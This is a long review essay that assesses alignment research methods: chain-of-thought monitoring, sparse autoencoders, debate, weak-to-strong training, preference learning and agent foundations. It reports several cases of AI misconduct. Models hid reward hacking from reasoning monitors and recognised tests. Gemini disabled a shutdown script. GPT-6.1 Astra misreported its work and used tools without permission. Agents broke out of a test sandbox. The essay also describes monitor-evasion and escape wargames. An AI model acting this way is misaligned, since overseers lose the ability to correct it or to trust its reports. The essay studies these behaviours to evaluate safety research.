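Developers can change these trends. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by much more than scaling alone would predict. Tests on which scores worsen as capability increases are therefore more useful for judging a safety method, because a better score is hard to get by making the model larger.

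### Google's accidental experiment

A proxy can also stop working because developers train a model on it. Some language models write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. For instance, a model might write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

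Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the company had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.
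- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the model must also have said less about each. Anyone counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

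In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, but we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in a leading model.

The reasoning was a good proxy at first, since it mentioned 89% of the shortcuts. Google needed a second measure, the solutions, to see that the proxy later failed. A team that trains on one measure should keep another that the training cannot affect.

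The reliability of written reasoning may also change with scale. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found models' poor control over their reasoning reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It based that on two proxies it admitted were imperfect: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they write. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

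### What can current models teach?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much any such measurement is worth. Some think the field should learn mainly from experiments on current models. Ren and colleagues argue that long verbal arguments predict the behaviour of neural networks badly, and that measurement should replace "alignment theory", by which they mean reasoning backwards from large future risks to present research problems. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes that capability will grow without large jumps, which is a reason to expect measurements on current models to carry over to later ones. Work on each model would then help researchers prepare for the next. The commentary *On Google's Safety Plan* points out that continuous progress can still be very fast, which would leave little time to learn from each model.

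Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distrust these experiments because they think the dangerous cases differ in kind from the ones tested. A system too weak to escape human control may behave well because misbehaving would fail. Once a system can succeed, people may not get a second chance to align it. Soares argued in 2022 that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment would, so a method might appear to work on every model until one is capable enough to escape control.

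Others say the field lacks a shared paradigm and needs conceptual work first. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, made sorting out "fundamental confusions about agency" the first step of his 2021 research plan. If researchers can't yet say what it means for a system to have a goal, they may carefully measure the wrong thing. The disagreement between tests with the same label gives this view some support.

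Kuhn's history of electricity, however, doesn't suggest that concepts must come first. Experimenters with a rough idea of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. The jar then led to a better idea, Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how it worked, which won over most of the field.

Ren and colleagues also conclude more about theory than their evidence supports. They studied only areas that already had benchmarks, and the theorists' main claims concern systems unlike any of the 26 models in the study. Ren and colleagues did show that intuition is a poor guide to whether a benchmark tracks capability.

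Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the experimenters about whether a method's results on safe models predict its results on dangerous ones. No experiment on a safe model can settle this completely, but researchers can check whether a method's earlier results stop predicting later ones as safe models gain abilities. They could pick an ability that might defeat a method, such as recognising tests, and write down the failure rate they expect before and after models acquire it. If several such forecasts came true, experiments on current models would deserve more trust. If a method worked steadily and then failed suddenly once models gained the ability, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who would dismiss the result either way might still be right about the danger, but a funder couldn't use that view to choose between experiments.

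A new definition that leads to better forecasts would be evidence of progress in conceptual work. An account of goals would earn more support, for example, if it predicted which models would misbehave and existing benchmarks did not. The case for putting concepts first would weaken if experimenters kept forecasting successfully while the definitions stayed unsettled.

### Questions for any direction

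1. What does it predict that its rivals do not? The forecast should concern a model that doesn't exist yet and include a number. "Oversight will get harder" is too vague, but "the method will still remove 70% of harmful actions on the next model" can fail.
2. How does its benefit change as the supervised model becomes more capable? The team should compare each model with and without the method at three or more levels of capability, and report how closely its benchmark tracks capability in general.
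3. Which input will run short? It may be expert judges, access to leading models, compute or realistic examples of the failure. If an expert needs an hour to check 100 answers, a million answers take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work.
4. Would anyone see it fail? A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a fault. If it misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing, more tests of the same kind won't help. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) asks of two of its main claims whether deception could have distorted the evidence. A team can check part of this by planting a known fault in a model and asking colleagues who don't know what it is to find it.

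## Judging interpretability research

In March 2025, researchers led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic ran a test of this kind. They trained a model with the hidden goal of doing whatever it predicted automated graders would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to find it. The three that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed, but it could only exchange messages with the model.

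Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. If it works, people might detect a dangerous goal even in a model that behaves perfectly whenever anyone is watching. The 2025 test is encouraging, but the successful teams also searched the training data, so the test doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped.

### What the programme assumes

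In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the programme's hard core as the claim that neural networks "contain implicit explanations which can be extracted and understood". This means that people can identify and understand parts of a network that explain what it does.

The strong version of the claim is that researchers could eventually explain a whole network this way. The weak version is that they could explain enough of it to answer particular questions, such as whether a model is hiding something. Claims about which tool finds the parts belong to the protective belt, so supporters could abandon the sparse autoencoder, the field's best-known tool, and keep either version.

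### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

For every token a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand. A feature is a property of the input that these numbers represent, such as the text being in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one feature.

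The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own pattern, or direction, across many neurons. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A feature's reading is the sum of each activation times the matching number in the feature's direction, with negative sums counted as zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and zero for the others. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5, half their true strength. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

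A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing:

1. It takes the activations *x* and calculates a strength *f* for each of a much larger number of candidate features, called latents. Most strengths should be zero.
2. It rebuilds the activations by adding up the latents' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength: *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant.
3. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents. The number λ sets the balance.
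4. Researchers read the passages that activate a latent most, guess what it represents, and check the guess by raising or lowering its strength and watching the model's output.

Nothing in the formula rewards latents that people can understand. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be readable.

A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they carry out a computation. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described one in Inception v1, an image network. Its car detector combined the outputs of earlier detectors and responded to windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part.

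### The case for promise

In May 2023, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented superposition as the obstacle to remove first. Olah was by then at Anthropic, which that October used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split 512 neurons of a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features, many of them readable. Seven months later, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

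In March 2025 Anthropic traced whole computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". If that account was right, replacing the Texas features with California ones should have changed the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. This small prediction could have failed, because the model might have memorised the answer, and nobody could have told from the output alone. Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

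Interpretability has had a more practical success in auditing new models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example with Engels and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted the direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Altering activations can itself cause odd behaviour, so the 8% is informative only if random changes of the same size have much less effect. Still, the ordinary test results were falsely reassuring, and work on the model's internals exposed this.

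Researchers made numerical forecasts for few of these results. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The goal has a date, but it is not a forecast, and nobody has a complete list of problems against which to measure "most".

### Google DeepMind's comparison

Google DeepMind made a clearer forecast, which was wrong. In an earlier update, its team had listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. By March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team wanted to know whether the work on SAEs was proving useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, they should already be competitive on some useful task.

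The team chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations, using weights fitted to labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with one or a few latents. The team predicted that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

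All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The final test used different prompt sources and different disguises.

| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Disguises for harmful prompts | Four jailbreaks, including role play and a computer-generated suffix | Two other jailbreaks |
| Harmless tasks that contain harmful text | Count its words; ignore it | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms |

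The team scored each probe by how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. A single latent could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar test, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

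The team also fitted a linear probe to the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On the unfamiliar test, this probe scored about 0.05 lower than the ordinary one. It ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe, because the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

The comparison had some flaws. The linear probe was so nearly perfect that SAEs could at best have matched it. SAEs had also helped improve the probe by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, an accidental difference that the team then removed. Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the probe.

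A result on one task wouldn't justify a change of direction, but other results were similar. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) compared probes on a wide range of datasets and found that those using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rarely did best. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that they repeatedly believed promising results for SAEs, only to see the advantage disappear once they tried hard to find a strong simple method. DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. The team kept using SAEs to explore a model or dataset when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

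### Is the aim itself misguided?

Two months later Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott attacked the hard core in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which led the "safetywashing" study. They argue that a large network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, a billionth as much. If an explanation that short were enough, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model to do the same job. A summary also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

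Interpretability research has had some disappointing results. In 2023, for instance, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the language model Chinchilla that handled one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's behavior.

The compression argument is strong against anyone who expects to understand a whole model at once. It is weaker against attempts to answer a single question, because an explanation of why a model said "Austin" can leave out nearly everything else the model has learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and say that such work has already made models more honest. DeepMind's linear probe, which used one direction across all the activations, supports their recommendation. But these patterns are also internal parts that people can identify, so Hendrycks and Hiscott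 reject the strong version of the hard core while keeping much of the weak one.

They also call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent", which is an exaggeration. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford, lists improvements that came from studying models' internals, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better alternatives to the Transformer. However, these are mostly gains in capability, so they are weak evidence that interpretability makes AI safer.

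### The turn to practical goals

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. In 2024 it had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. It concluded that it had learned little from this, because nobody knew what accuracy would be enough. Projects would now start from a safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for that problem. Researchers would first try the methods that took the least effort, and would normally drop a direction that showed no promise within two weeks.

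One of the team's examples shows how far this approach can move from the original programme. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. After that, the model always complied. This was good safety research, but it needed no access to the model's internals, so it is not evidence for the hard core. The team says its broader approach is not mechanistic interpretability.

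Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a safety method whose workings people understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails. He also points to progress. In a well-known circuit from 2022, it took over two dozen attention heads (units that move information between words) to explain one simple behaviour. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team works with small models that it trained from scratch to have few connections, and it has not shown that the method works on an ordinary model.

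Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of. One reader objected that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question, because it would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change the answer. If Gao settles for less certainty than that, his aim starts to resemble Nanda's.

### Results from 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's latents with ordinary sentences. One copy of a model turns activations into a description, another turns the description back into activations, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, which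 its output did not mention. The researchers confirmed their main findings by other means. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents equipped with the tool beat the alternatives, and could succeed without the training data that had helped the human teams in 2025.

But training does not directly reward true descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the practical turn, argues that the describing model can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence. It also warns that a field judged by its scores on practical tasks could stop producing understanding at all.

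Hope for the strong version revived in October, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the tangle inside networks (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review). He had re-examined a neuron in Inception v1, an old image network, that responded to both cars and cats, and concluded that it detected a V shape common to both. Potts called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata has promised results on modern language models, which will test his argument better than one neuron in Inception v1.

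On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from seeking full understanding over the past year. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

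### Healthy change or retreat?

The turn is a retreat from the strong version. Two leading teams no longer organise their work around it, although Nanda's team says that some of the field should. Both teams announced the change and explained what had gone wrong, which is the kind of public record Lakatos wanted.

For the weak version, this looks like a healthy change in the protective belt, except that a good adjustment should lead to new predictions and at first this one didn't. Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the SAEs' failure and could not choose between them. Researchers doing the practical work have since found that two Claude models recognised tests without revealing it. Those were real discoveries, but nobody seems to have forecast how often this would occur, so the programme deserves only modest credit for novel prediction.

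Researchers have mostly not measured how well interpretability tools work as models become more capable. In 2024 OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents, and the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The information the SAE lost may include what gives stronger models their additional abilities. The need for such tools is growing as models' written reasoning becomes less reliable, but that doesn't mean the tools are keeping up with the models.

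Expert time has been the scarcest input to interpretability research. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. If each transcript had only 5,000 words, and every 50 words took three hours, tracing the circuits behind them all would take 195 working years. Natural-language tools and AI agents could greatly reduce this time. Investigators can also lack access to the model. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR, one of the investigating organisations, could not query the main model involved, and that its 91-page report never mentions interpretability.

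It is hard to tell when an interpretability tool has failed, because a tool that misses deception gives the same result as one applied to a model that isn't deceptive. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that failing to find misalignment "tells us little". A clean result is stronger evidence of safety the more often the tool catches real faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and the tool never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 2.7% if the tool catches 75% of such goals, but only to 8.2% if it catches 20%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting faults, though faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

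As of December 2026, the weak version deserves sustained funding, with most of it going to audits that use a model's internals. Full understanding deserves a small, protected group of researchers, because it could be very valuable but has had little success so far. Funders should require evidence of a benefit on some other task before they support further work to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately.

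A blind trial by the end of 2027 could change this verdict. Researchers would plant faults in models at three levels of capability. Half the auditors would see the models' internals, and the other half would see only outputs and written reasoning. Both groups would have equal time and no access to training data. With 100 audits per group at each level, a 20-percentage-point lead in success rate would be hard to attribute to chance. Funders should expand the work if auditors with access to internals had such a lead at every level, and cut it back if the lead disappeared on the strongest models. For full understanding, the result to watch for is one Gao describes, in which a model as large as GPT-1 still works after researchers replace its activations with values predicted from their written explanations.

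## Judging oversight methods, value training and theory

Looking inside a model may reveal a bad goal, but developers still have to train the model towards a good one and check its work. Scalable oversight is meant to help with the checking, value training to give the model a good goal, and theoretical research to clarify what it means for a machine to have a goal. A funder can ask the same questions about each: what it predicts, whether its benefit lasts as models become more capable, which input will run short, and whether anyone would notice if it failed.

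### Debate between models

Someone who asks a model a hard question usually gets one answer and arguments for it, a setup researchers call consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

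One testable prediction about debate is that judges should do better with it than with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which they did, but the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In some studies the judge also couldn't see the relevant passage, so a debater could help just by quoting it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both advantages in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by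 7 to 10 percentage points in those pairs. The critic made no difference in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this explanation. Letting the models reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique would do as well with less compute.

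They used only AI judges, which may be poor substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found mixed results for AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be due to chance.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers. A judge that relies on two models reaching agreement also has little protection if they agree to deceive it.

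### Training a strong model with a weaker one

Weak-to-strong training dispenses with the argument and asks whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a poor teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human. The small model labelled examples, making mistakes, and the team trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

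share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share recovered with simple training | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Often about half | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to over 40% | Falls |
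| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10% | Stays low |

Adding a training term that encouraged the student to favor its own answers over the teacher's helped a lot on the language tests. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked on every task.

The last row deserves the most weight, because developers use models trained on that task to grade other models. The experiment was probably easier than the real problem. The large models had read plenty of human-level text, so the right answers were already familiar. They had little experience of small models' mistakes, whereas a future model will know in detail how people judge things and could learn to imitate those judgments instead of giving the right answers. In 2023 a funder had good reason to pay for more of this work but no reason to rely on the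 method.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, as in chess. If the ratings are *E*ₒ for the overseer and *E*ₚ for the opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

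*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₚ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time. The team related these ratings to general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on users' votes. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed on a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

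| Game | The overseer's task | As models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
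| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI doesn't | 9.4% |

At that gap, debate does little better than a judge tossing a coin, who would be right half the time, though it still clearly outscores the other games. As the gap widens further, success in the other games keeps falling, while debate settles at about 50%.

An invented example shows how far working in stages can help. Suppose an overseer is rated 300 points above an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. If the overseer tries to oversee a model 400 points stronger in a single step, it is 100 points behind and has a 36% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead at each step, so each step succeeds 64% of the time and both succeed 41% of the time. If the gap doubles to 800 points, the best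 plan takes four steps and succeeds only 17% of the time.

The percentages deserve little trust because the games are simple and the opponents were instructed to deceive. The direction of the results is more believable, and it suggests that developers should train models in small steps and use the strongest model they trust as the overseer. Together with the results of Elasky and colleagues, it also suggests that debate is most useful when the critic knows moderately more than the judge but the judge can still check the critic's claims.

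Researchers usually test oversight by giving non-experts AI help and having experts mark the results, which stops working once models surpass the experts. In mathematics, a proof checker could mark the results instead. Researchers could put errors into some difficult AI-written proofs, then have a weaker judge hear a debate about each proof without seeing the checker's verdict. If debate still helped the judge on proofs that no available expert could assess, that would be much better evidence than expert-marked tests provide.

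### Learning from human preferences

The best-established form of value training began in 2017, the year of OpenAI's sentiment neuron. Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind wanted to train agents for goals that nobody could write down as a score. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A second network, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. If the reward model gives the clips scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

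e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

An option with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being chosen. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which a person made in less than an hour.

The result was a good early signal because the method needed little human time and the same procedure could serve many goals. In OpenAI's anniversary essay, Sam Altman called it "a rudimentary path to aligning an AI with human values". The method did scale. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method.

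Its main weakness, also visible in 2017, is that the reward model learns what people approve of, even when they are mistaken. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Suppose a model has failed at a task. If it admits this, graders approve 30% of the time, and if it presents the work as finished, they approve whenever they miss the fault. They miss it 10% of the time on easy tasks, so training favours honesty there, but 50% of the time on hard tasks, where the same training favours pretending to have succeeded.

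Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes this pattern in current models, though as a personal judgement. The models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that software cannot easily check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls most current models "pretty well aligned", but its author is still very worried about future ones.

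### Principles and the reasons for them

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model on written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and a model then uses them to choose between answers. This saves a lot of human labour. But the original method began with training on human preferences, and a model that grades by principles can miss faults in answers that are hard to judge.

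Rules also can't cover every case. A model that has learned only to ask before deleting files has no guidance about overwriting them. If it has learned that the rule exists because people want to be able to recover their work, it should ask in both cases. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains the company's reasons at length.

OpenAI took a similar step on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built on five values: faithfulness to what people intend (the most basic), minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and caring about those affected. Newsroom America's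 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added advice on using context to work out what people want.

The revision describes a target, so it isn't evidence that models will meet it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring training methods to help them learn the principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the revision close to the old version in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

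A developer could test whether it helps to train a model on the reasons for its rules. The developer would train two copies of a model on the same rules and the same number of examples, but teach only one copy the reasons. Outsiders would then write test situations that the rules don't cover. If learning the reasons helps, the copy that learned them should do better, and its lead should last when the developer repeats the test with larger models.

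### The evidence of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two ways. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it wasn't always honest about what it had done and that it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

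This is good evidence that value training doesn't automatically improve with capability. We would also expect a model to misreport its own work if its graders reward convincing results. But one model doesn't establish a trend, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, however, so a model can behave better while becoming harder to oversee. OpenAI's tests caught the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but they would be less likely to catch a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

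Christiano, who helped invent learning from human feedback, now thinks its weakness is urgent. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he defined alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they called learning from human feedback a "temporary band-aid".

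Christiano also said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

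Christiano knows the method as well as anyone, and he recently joined OpenAI's board, so his warning deserves attention. But his probabilities are personal judgements that are hard to check, since three years without a takeover would be only twice as likely if the risk over that period were zero as if it were 50%. His claim about training is more useful to a funder. If he is right, models should conceal a growing share of their failures as tasks become harder to check. Developers can measure this by using tasks with faults that they know about but the graders don't.

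### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mostly mathematical study of goals, beliefs and choices in a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. Its researchers want definitions precise enough to prove, for instance, that a system will keep accepting correction as it becomes more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work.

One of its best-known results, from 2016, fills a gap in probability theory. The standard theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it must give every provable statement a probability of 1. Yet someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π can reasonably be 10% sure that it is a 7. A system that predicts its own future reasoning faces the same kind of uncertainty, because it hasn't yet done the calculations.

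Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treated such probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. They called a reasoner a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could sell the shares and gain an average of 10 cents on each. The team proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that such a reasoner learns many mathematical patterns well before it can prove them. The program is far too slow for practical use, and the result has had no visible effect on how laboratories train models.

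A decade with little practical effect should count heavily against the field only if a theory that works would probably have produced results by then. Suppose a funder gives the field a 20% chance of eventually working. If a theory that will eventually work has a 5% chance each year of producing something usable, ten years without a result lower the funder's estimate only to 13%. If the yearly chance is 30%, the same ten years lower it to 0.7%. Nobody knows which rate to expect, particularly for a field with so few researchers.

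MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI was judging the time available, so its decision leaves open what the theory could achieve in thirty years.

Defenders reply that benchmarks are the wrong test for early theory. Nate Soares of MIRI argued this in 2015 using the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Nobody could run it, so it would have scored nothing on any benchmark, but it made clear what a practical program had to approximate.

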